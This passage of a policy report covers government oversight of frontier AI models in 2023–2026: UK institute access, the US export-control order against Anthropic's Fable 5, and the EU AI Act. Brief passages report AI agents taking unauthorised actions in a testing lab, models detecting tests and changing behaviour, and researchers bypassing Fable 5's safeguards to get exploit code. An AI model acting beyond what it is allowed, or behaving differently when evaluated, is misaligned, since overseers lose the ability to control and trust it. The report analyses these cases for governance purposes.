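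The researchers also doubted that testing a model could establish much about safety. A developer can train the model on the test questions or choose favorable tests. Even when a developer does neither, the results are weak evidence that a product built on the model is safe, because safety depends on who uses the product and for what.

They complained mainly that the institute could not block a release or attach conditions to one. They compared this with testing new drugs to the drug company's own standards, with no regulator able to refuse approval. They wanted Parliament to give the institute and other regulators the power to compel access to models, training data and documents, and to keep unsafe products off the market. They warned that effective regulation would be expensive. Established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and companies might have to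 pay for an AI regulator through fees or levies.

There is some tension in this argument, because if current tests cannot show whether a model is safe, a decision to block one would often rest on weak evidence, and the company could reasonably contest it. The Ada Lovelace Institute replied in effect that the tests are weak partly because companies have too much influence over them, and that regulators in other industries get better evidence because they can refuse approval. This is plausible for drugs, where regulators have had decades to learn what evidence to ask for, but in 2024 nobody had comparable experience with frontier models.

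The claim that testing is "meaningless" without a power to block releases was also overstated. A company usually wants to know about a serious flaw in its product, and the dozens of vulnerabilities the institute has since found were worth finding. A power to block releases matters most when the company disagrees about how serious a flaw is or would rather not know about it.

### The access record since 2023

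The institute's access improved after 2024, and then became less reliable for reasons that had little to do with the quality of its work.

| When | Developer and model | Access for the institute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic | A promise of access before release |
| April 2024 | The same four companies | Three had reportedly not yet given it |
| Late 2024 | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet; OpenAI's o1 | Before release, in joint tests with the US institute |
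| March 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Only after the public release |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos preview | Yes; the institute published an evaluation of its cyber abilities |
| Early September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Before the public release |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | None before release |
| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly withheld until a US review |
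| 12 October 2026 | The latest generation of models | Tests under way |

Because the institute had access to the Mythos preview, its staff could test the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A government that wants to know how soon such attacks will become easy needs this kind of information, preferably before the model is widely available.

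Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had given the model to comparable American organisations before release, but not to the British institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says the newspaper called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The complaints of 2024 and Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that the institute's earlier access was less consistent than this implies.

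The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with industry partners, including Anthropic, and had just tested GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web, the next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception.

The next launches came on 22 September, when Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI introduced two more GPT-6 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test them, citing Politico. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with Britain until US agencies had tested them. An American official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies", and that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. A British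 official confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

The White House request is a better explanation for the institute's loss of access than retaliation. There is no evidence that the companies were retaliating, though the institute had caught agents from both of them taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory that August. Anthropic had said when it released Mythos 5.1 that the model was available only to American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

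On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without displeasing the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

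Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from the first report of the request to the reversal. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, with 40 days between its release and the Telegraph's story. The three models launched on 22 September had been out for almost three weeks by then, so the reversal came too late for them to be tested before release.

A company can easily set aside a voluntary commitment when a more powerful government asks for something else. Anthropic apparently complied with a White House request without being ordered to, and Britain could not enforce the promise the company had made to it in 2023.

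### The promised bill and the October amendment

British governments have said that voluntary access would not be enough eventually. By early 2024, Conservative ministers had acknowledged that AI would eventually require legislation. Labour won the election that July after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech later that month included a softer version of the promise. The government then repeatedly postponed the bill, and the plan lapsed.

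Ministers turned instead to a bill about computer security, which would update the 2018 rules on the security of networks that essential services depend on. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the government introduced it in November 2025 and the House of Commons passed it on 16 June 2026. In August, while the bill was in the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron proposed adding AI products to the digital services it covered, partly to find out whether it already applied to chatbots. Another of her amendments, in a list published by UK Parliament, would have given the institute a statutory role by allowing either it or the Information Commission, the data protection regulator, to determine that a digital service posed a risk to public safety.

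By early September ministers were exploring stronger powers, which would let them restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). On 12 October the Cabinet Office said it would look at using the bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI-related risks, including the risk that autonomous systems escape human oversight. It also wanted a way to identify and report near misses. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

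A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a fairly modest purpose, to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would set out the details in secondary legislation (rules they make under an Act) after consulting industry.

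Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes much broader powers. The new clause would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to test their own models. The government could impose sanctions on companies that refused. A developer could count as a critical supplier under the clause if, for example, an energy company or data centre used its model, even if the user had built its own system on an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download).

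These accounts are compatible, because a clause with a limited purpose can still grant wide powers. Many essential services are likely to use frontier models, directly or through other software, so the clause could cover most of the leading developers as suppliers. It is less suitable for tests before release, since services don't receive a model until its developer releases it. The clause might already cover that developer, however, because of an earlier model.

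Smith also objected to the timing. The government tabled the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, which probably left a single day for debate. This is a fair complaint about such a far-reaching power. Leaving the details to secondary legislation would limit scrutiny further, since Parliament can rarely amend it.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to look at the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill would also require regulated organisations to notify regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, of significant cyber incidents within 24 hours and send them a fuller report within 72 hours.

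The table gives the institute's powers as they stand and what the October clause would add, on Smith's broad reading.

| Question | The institute without the clause | With the October clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can the body compel information? | No; companies choose what to share | Probably, about AI-related cyber incidents |
| 2. Can it inspect or test? | Only with the company's consent | Yes; the government could inspect developers and test their systems |
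| 3. Can it make rules or license? | No; it publishes methods and advice | In part; the government could require developers to test models, with details in secondary legislation |
| 4. Can it stop an activity? | No | Unclear; Smith mentions sanctions, but no power to halt a release |
| 5. Can it punish? | No | Yes; sanctions for companies that refuse |
| 6. Has it used any of these powers? | It has none to use | No; the clause was not in force in early December 2026 |

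The powers in the right-hand column would belong to the government. The institute's staff would be the obvious people to carry out the tests, but the institute's own legal position might hardly change. Even if the clause stays in the bill and the bill passes quickly, the consultation and secondary legislation would have to follow, so nobody could use the new powers until well over three years after the institute's founding.

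### Ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, thought Britain needed much more than this. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praised the institute's work but said that "AISI is not a regulator". The committee warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagreed about safety.

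The committee identified ten gaps in British law and policy:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. No law gives the authorities access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
4. Controls are too weak on training, on containment, and on what companies do with models internally before release.
5. Developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before release.
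6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The government has no power to restrict or halt the deployment of a model.
8. Safeguards are insufficient for releases that a developer cannot reverse.
9. People harmed by AI lack adequate ways to obtain redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The second and seventh gaps matter most for control, and the powers to compel access and to stop a release would each be much less useful without the other. If the institute could compel access but nobody could stop a release, it might find a serious danger and then have to rely on persuasion. Ministers who could stop a release would depend on what the company told them if the institute had no access.

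The fourth gap shows why testing a model shortly before release is late. The company may already have been using the model for its own work for months, and the model could cause harm there if the company's containment fails. The eighth gap applies especially to open-weight models. The government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

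The committee wanted to keep the institute's voluntary relationships, and said that both its cooperation with companies and its access to talent "must be protected and strengthened". It also recommended combining several approaches, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. As a select committee, it can press ministers to act but cannot make law, so its recommendations are not binding.

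### Would compulsion cost Britain access?

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Reynolds argued that American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them, so a British law could do little to restrain the models' development and might leave Britain without the technology it needs to defend itself. The day before, according to Business Quarter, Metreweli had said that giving independent researchers access to models before commercial release should be an established requirement of AI development. Metreweli compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines.

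Reynolds's position conflicts less with the October amendment than it first appears to, because the amendment is based on the risks to essential services, whereas a general testing law would apply to every advanced model before anyone in Britain could buy it. But a developer that disliked the general law enough to leave might also dislike inspections under the amendment.

The underlying problem is bargaining power. A foreign company that receives a British order can comply, pay the penalty or leave the market, so Britain cannot credibly threaten a cost greater than the value of doing business there. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought a market of nearly 70 million people was valuable enough to make access a condition of entry. Britain also has some leverage through the companies' British offices. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American.

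Smith cites some evidence on how often regulation delays or prevents the release of AI models. The Centre for the Governance of AI compared releases in Britain and the European Union with releases in the United States, and found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The EU has a broad law on AI and Britain does not, so the difference of four percentage points is a first guess at how many more releases a stricter regime might delay or prevent.

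On those figures, the effect would be noticeable but small, with roughly nine in ten releases still reaching the EU on time. The EU's AI law may not account for the whole difference, because EU data protection and competition rules also affect AI products. Smith blames regulatory friction for the British delays, but the British figure also shows that developers sometimes hold products back from a country without a general AI law.

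The figures have weaknesses as an answer to Reynolds. They count every release equally, though missing one exceptionally capable model could matter more than a dozen late updates. The EU is also a much larger market, so a company might tolerate rules there that would persuade it to skip Britain. A law requiring companies to hand over unreleased models would also demand more than most of the rules behind these delays. Reynolds may be right about such a law, but the figures give little support to the idea that any binding rule would cut Britain off from new models.

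The events of September are also awkward for Reynolds because Britain had refrained from passing a law on frontier AI, and the institute still lost early access after a decision in Washington. But they are awkward for supporters of a British law as well. If one had been in force, Anthropic would have had to choose between a legal duty in Britain and a request from its own government. It would probably have followed the request, because the American government can do it far more damage. The British government would then have had to punish an American company for respecting an American security policy, or admit that it would not enforce its law.

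### Expertise and trust

Some people think the institute's best way to get access to models is to be useful to the companies that make them. A company that submits a model gets a free examination by specialists, some of whom know things about weapons and cyber attacks that the company could not learn elsewhere. It can also tell customers and politicians that a government has tested its model. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said after the Mythos 5.1 decision that the British institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, and called the decision a "worrying precedent".

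On this view, compulsion could do harm. A company that now talks freely to the institute's researchers might send lawyers instead and disclose only what the law required. Researchers who joined to study models might not want to become inspectors. These harms are hard to measure, but a technical body that lost its best people would struggle to use any new powers.

The record supports part of this view. Companies let the institute test the Mythos preview and GPT-6 Astra although they had no legal duty to. Expertise may also have helped to restore access in October, but it did not guarantee access, since the institute was just as expert in September as in August. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that a body which relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute instead expects Washington to treat its lead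 in AI increasingly as a security asset, and called any British strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute for more than another two years "unserious".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should depend less on early access to models. It could help British companies become trusted testers, set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and study neglected problems such as how to identify and trace the actions of AI agents. They see the institute's independence from both AI superpowers as an advantage. This work would be useful, and an uncooperative developer could do little to prevent it, but it would also make the institute less of a check on the next frontier model.

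A legal power can coexist with a cooperative relationship. Euratom's inspectors normally work with the operators of nuclear plants, even though the law allows Euratom to take over a company that breaks the rules. Parliament could leave the institute as a research body and give a separate regulator the power to demand access when a company refuses. The researchers would then keep some distance from enforcement, and companies would know that refusing them might lead the regulator to step in. This arrangement would still be weak against a foreign company that preferred to leave the UK.

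Compelled access would also have technical limits. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and that full access to their weights and training logs does not solve this. A legal right to test a model is more useful to people who can interpret the results, so the institute's expertise would remain valuable under a stricter law.

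The government would prefer an international agreement. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and plans to propose a Manchester Compact on AI safety, with common technical standards, transparency and independent verification. If the main AI powers agreed to the same tests, a developer would gain little by avoiding Britain. But the United States and China would both have to accept them, and at the UN the United States voted against even appointing a scientific panel. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has reserved the right to introduce British protections before the negotiations end.

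## The US institute and the export-control order of June 2026

The US government's AI institute, like Britain's, cannot make a company hand over a model or hold one back. But on a Friday afternoon in June 2026, the department that houses the institute sent Anthropic a letter under export law, and by that night nobody could use the company's two newest models. A list of AI institutions would include the institute but probably leave out the export-control office, which mostly deals with goods such as chips.

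### An institute inside a standards agency

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit. The Commerce Department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidance but does not regulate. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden had signed two days before the announcement, gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for testing models, and much of that work went to the institute.

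Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for 2024. Bills that would have established it in law did not pass that year, so it depended on the goodwill of whoever ran the department.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily signed an agreement to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 jointly with Britain.

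In June 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre is now the industry's main contact in government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests models for dangerous abilities in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry, helps to write standards, and compares American models with foreign ones. In autumn 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It could test them without DeepSeek's permission because anyone could download the weights, but it needs the developer's consent to test the leading American models, whose weights are secret.

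### The reporting duty of 2023

Most of the 2023 executive order gave instructions to federal agencies. Its main requirement for AI developers, in section 4.2, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information about it. Companies that were developing certain powerful models, or intended to, had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

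The order called these models "dual-use foundation models". They had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well at tasks that seriously threatened security, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons or automating cyber attacks. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. Until the Commerce Department replaced it, the practical test was whether training had used more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. A threshold like this is easy to check, but it goes out of date as developers learn to train more capable models with the same amount of computing.

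The duty only gave the government information. Officials could not have used an alarming test result to halt training or block a release. A person who wilfully refused to report risked a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

The White House said in January 2024 that developers had begun to report, and that September the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finished the rule. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, now lists the order as defunct. The United States had required its leading developers to report on their models for about a year. Presidents could both impose and remove this duty quickly, without waiting for Congress.

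### The order of 2 June 2026

The Trump administration returned to the subject after Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber attacks. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers would be able to ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before it went to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners, who would get the model before the public.

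The order did not mention CAISI. It required officials to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, on the design of the framework, but it did not require the NSA to consult NIST about designating a model. This was sensible in that the NSA knows far more about offensive hacking than a standards agency does. But it meant that the government had founded an institute to test AI and then left the most consequential judgement about a model to the NSA.

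Trump's order also ruled out any reading that would authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, pointed out that he had little choice, because the order did not invoke any statute that would support compulsory licensing, and the courts would soon have blocked a licensing requirement without one.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer networks. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and the British institute had both helped test those safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

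Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report, and at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

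The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that export controls were a last resort. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official told Fox Business much the same. Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the danger, that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other companies' models could find them too. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

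Anthropic later published more evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reporting that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and outsiders could use most of them. The government, by contrast, published no evidence. If the tests are right, taking Fable offline denied attackers very little.

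Still, the order led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also rejects more harmless requests from programmers. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

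Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, lend them technical staff, and provide computing power for their research. Some of this continued existing work, but the government had better access after the dispute than before it. CAISI proved useful without any power of its own, because somebody had to judge whether the repaired safeguards were good enough. This is a reason to found technical bodies early, even if other officials decide what to do with their findings.

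### The legal basis

The government has not published the letter or named the law behind it. The best guess, according to both Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. On that reading, the order worked as follows:

1. American export rules cover software and technical information as well as physical goods.
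2. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".
3. The Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, starting at once. It does not have to publish a draft rule or invite comments, and it has often used such letters to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.
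4. A wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The department can also impose civil fines and take away a company's right to export.

The method was familiar, but Just Security called the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world and a product that had faced no export restrictions. Rozenshtein described it as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The Biden administration had briefly put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration withdrew that rule.

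A weak point in the legal argument is that it is unclear what Anthropic was exporting. Weights are the easiest thing to treat as controlled technology, but Fable's users never receive them. They send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back. Controlling only the weights would mainly have shut out Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. The government could instead treat dangerous answers, such as instructions that help someone attack a network, as controlled technology. That might justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if the filters could not be trusted to catch them.

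The broadest theory is that using the model from abroad is itself an export. Export law has not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote use of controlled technology, which would have been unnecessary if the law already clearly covered such use. Another difficulty is that the power to send these letters, as Just Security describes it, covers activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, while the public argument about Fable was about cyber attacks. Anthropic complied, and no court ruled on any of these issues.

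### Where export controls stop

The letter led Anthropic to shut down both models worldwide only because the company could not sort its customers by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish who their users are. A company with such controls could obey a similar letter and keep serving Americans. The government would then have less power to halt a model, even though the law had not changed.

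Export controls also do little to address many of the risks that AI institutes study. An American criminal could keep using a dangerous model under a perfectly enforced ban on foreign users. So could its developer, even if the danger came from the model's behaviour inside the company.

The United States also cannot withdraw models that it doesn't control. In *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, Cody (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that reproduced the Fable demonstration. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Sherman (2026) writes that controls on software and data have historically fared much worse than controls on physical goods. A government can seize chips at a port, but it may have no way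 to tell that a file was copied. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help with open-weight models, but only at certain chokepoints.

Export law therefore works fairly well when an American company runs a powerful model on its own computers and wants to stay on good terms with the US government. Most of the leading models in 2026 fit this description.

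### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI released the next major model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had planned an open launch and said the company had limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-intelligence firm RANE. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had allowed OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

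OpenAI had received a request that it could lawfully have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited launch, argued that the voluntary programme in the June order had turned out to be compulsory preapproval.

A week after the broad launch, CNBC reported that officials were now deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models early, a choice the developers had previously made themselves. The report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed sources. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. That may be formally true, since nobody had to file an application, but OpenAI still waited until the government was satisfied, as a company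 would if it needed a licence.

The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, roughly when the 60 days ran out, but the administration did not publish it. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described the result as a licensing system in all but name. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal-affairs site Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to the text, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. The last point mattered to Britain, which had just lost early access for several weeks after a White House request. Outsiders could not tell whether the framework had required that request, allowed it, or was unrelated to it.

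### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed an AI safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Five days later he announced a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

The accord was another voluntary commitment, like the White House pledges of 2023. Semafor called it nonbinding, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that it originally had no dates and still has no penalties. On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety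 of its models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards of internal control and reviews by company boards are due in January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The new dates make the accord more precise but not more binding. They should have some effect, since several companies hurried to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit. But the companies are to hire their auditors about a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, which is an odd order. Listed American companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, but the law requires those audits and a public board inspects the auditors, neither of which is true under the accord.

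An older law might give the promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission has long taken action against companies that broke their published privacy policies, arguing that they had deceived their customers. It could try the same argument against a company that advertised an independent safety audit and never had one. The argument would be much harder to make against a company that quietly missed the deadline.

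### The six questions, twice

The answers for CAISI are close to those for the British institute. The answers for the federal government are quite different.

| Question | The institute (CAISI) | The federal government as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can it compel information? | No | In part; the Commerce Department can demand records in export cases, but the general duty to report on frontier models ended in January 2025 |
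| 2. Can it inspect or test? | Only with the developer's consent, unless the weights are public | No general right; it can press for tests before lifting an order |
| 3. Can it make rules or license? | Guidelines and voluntary standards only | Yes, for exports; no law requires a licence to release a model at home |
| 4. Can it stop an activity? | No | Yes, where export law applies; how far that law covers remote use is disputed |
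| 5. Can it punish? | No | Yes, for breaches of export law, with fines, prison and the loss of export rights |
| 6. Has it used any of these powers? | It has none to use, though it has tested models by agreement | Yes; the reporting duty in 2024 and the export controls of June 2026 |

Congress passed the export law in 2018, five years before the institute existed and four years before the release of ChatGPT, when nobody was thinking of chatbots. Officials first used the law to cut off access to an AI model in 2026, two and a half years after the institute opened. Whether the United States had binding authority before or after it had the institute therefore depends on whether that authority is dated from when a usable power became law or from when it was first used.

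The right-hand column is also less orderly than the one for the Atomic Energy Commission, which held its powers under a single Act that specified what it should license and inspect. The powers over AI belong to several agencies and come from laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The government can therefore stop a model more easily than it can demand to inspect one, which is unusual because inspection normally comes first.

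### Power without published criteria

The June letter was binding authority for this report's purposes, because it rested at least plausibly on a law and Anthropic faced severe penalties if it refused. It is harder to say whether the letter counts as governance, because the government never published the standard that Fable had failed to meet.

Officials had some good reasons to act this way. They cut off access three days after the release of a model they thought was dangerous. A new statute would have taken months at best, and the British clause of October 2026 was still not law in December. Publishing exact criteria could also help attackers if they revealed which hacking abilities worried the NSA. Rules fixed in advance may also be wrong when the technology is new. The Atomic Energy Commission judged its first power reactors case by case for the same reason, although a company at least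 knew that it had to apply and what to submit.

Some officials want to keep using export controls this way. Emil Michael, a senior technology official at the Pentagon, argued in October that they could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The GPT-5.6 launch suggests he has a point, since one forceful order changed the behaviour of a company that had not received it, an effect few of the summit declarations have had.

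But companies can only prepare for a standard they know about. Anthropic tested Fable with the government before launch but didn't learn what would count as an unacceptable flaw until after the release. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for judging security risks, which leaves officials to choose between emergency export controls and private pressure. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy". Secret standards may also weaken safety research. If one report of a narrow flaw can get a product pulled from the market, companies will have more reason to look for flaws in rivals' models and less reason to be open about their own.

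Because the government did not publish its reasons, favouritism is also hard to rule out. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute over its military contract. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, called the approach arbitrary, after-the-fact licensing. But the government lifted the controls in less than three weeks and asked OpenAI, which it had not been fighting, to delay its own model. The evidence fits a genuine security scare at least as well as a vendetta, and there was probably some of both.

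Courts offer companies limited protection. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from most of the ordinary law on judicial review, so a company would have to make a narrower argument, for instance that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. American courts require a system for licensing speech to have clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, but they have not settled whether a model or its answers count as speech. A company that is losing customers every day may also prefer a quick deal to a lawsuit that could set a good precedent, as Anthropic apparently did.

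The June order should still count as authority. Scoring it as zero would rank the most forceful action any government had taken against a frontier model below a declaration. It should count for less as evidence that the United States will control the next dangerous model, because nobody outside the administration can predict when officials would use the power again. They could ignore a serious danger from a company they favor, or overreact to a small one from a company they dislike, without breaking a published rule.

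Almost none of the critics oppose the government having such a power. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, but warns that discretionary White House decisions could become a permanent system. Anthropic said on the day it received the letter that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

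A statute need not slow the government much. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner proposes that Congress let the executive restrict a model temporarily, provided that it discloses the restriction, the company can challenge it in court, and perhaps Congress can override it. Under such a law, officials could still have acted within three days of Fable's release, but they would then have had to explain why they did.

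## Binding AI laws in the European Union, California and China

The European Union, California and China have already put duties on AI developers into published law, which is part of what critics want from Washington. China's rules have applied since August 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and California's law took effect in January 2026. The EU gained the power to enforce its rules on the most capable models in August 2026, but no new institution opened on that date or on either of the earlier two.

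### The EU's AI Office and AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office within its own staff in January 2024. The AI Act, which covers systems ranging from chatbots to software that screens job applicants, came into force on 1 August 2024. It also provided for an AI Board of national representatives, a Scientific Panel of independent experts, and an Advisory Forum. The forum did not hold its second meeting until November 2026, when it elected its chairs and adopted rules of procedure (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A count of new institutions would give the EU four points for these bodies. But only the Commission holds the Act's powers over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It uses these powers through the AI Office, and the Scientific Panel can prompt it to act by formally warning of a danger.

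Every developer of a general-purpose model must document how it works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, test the models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's revoked order.

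Four articles give the Commission its powers. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks these powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | None beyond a formal request |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include the source code | The documents are insufficient, or the Scientific Panel has warned of a systemic risk |
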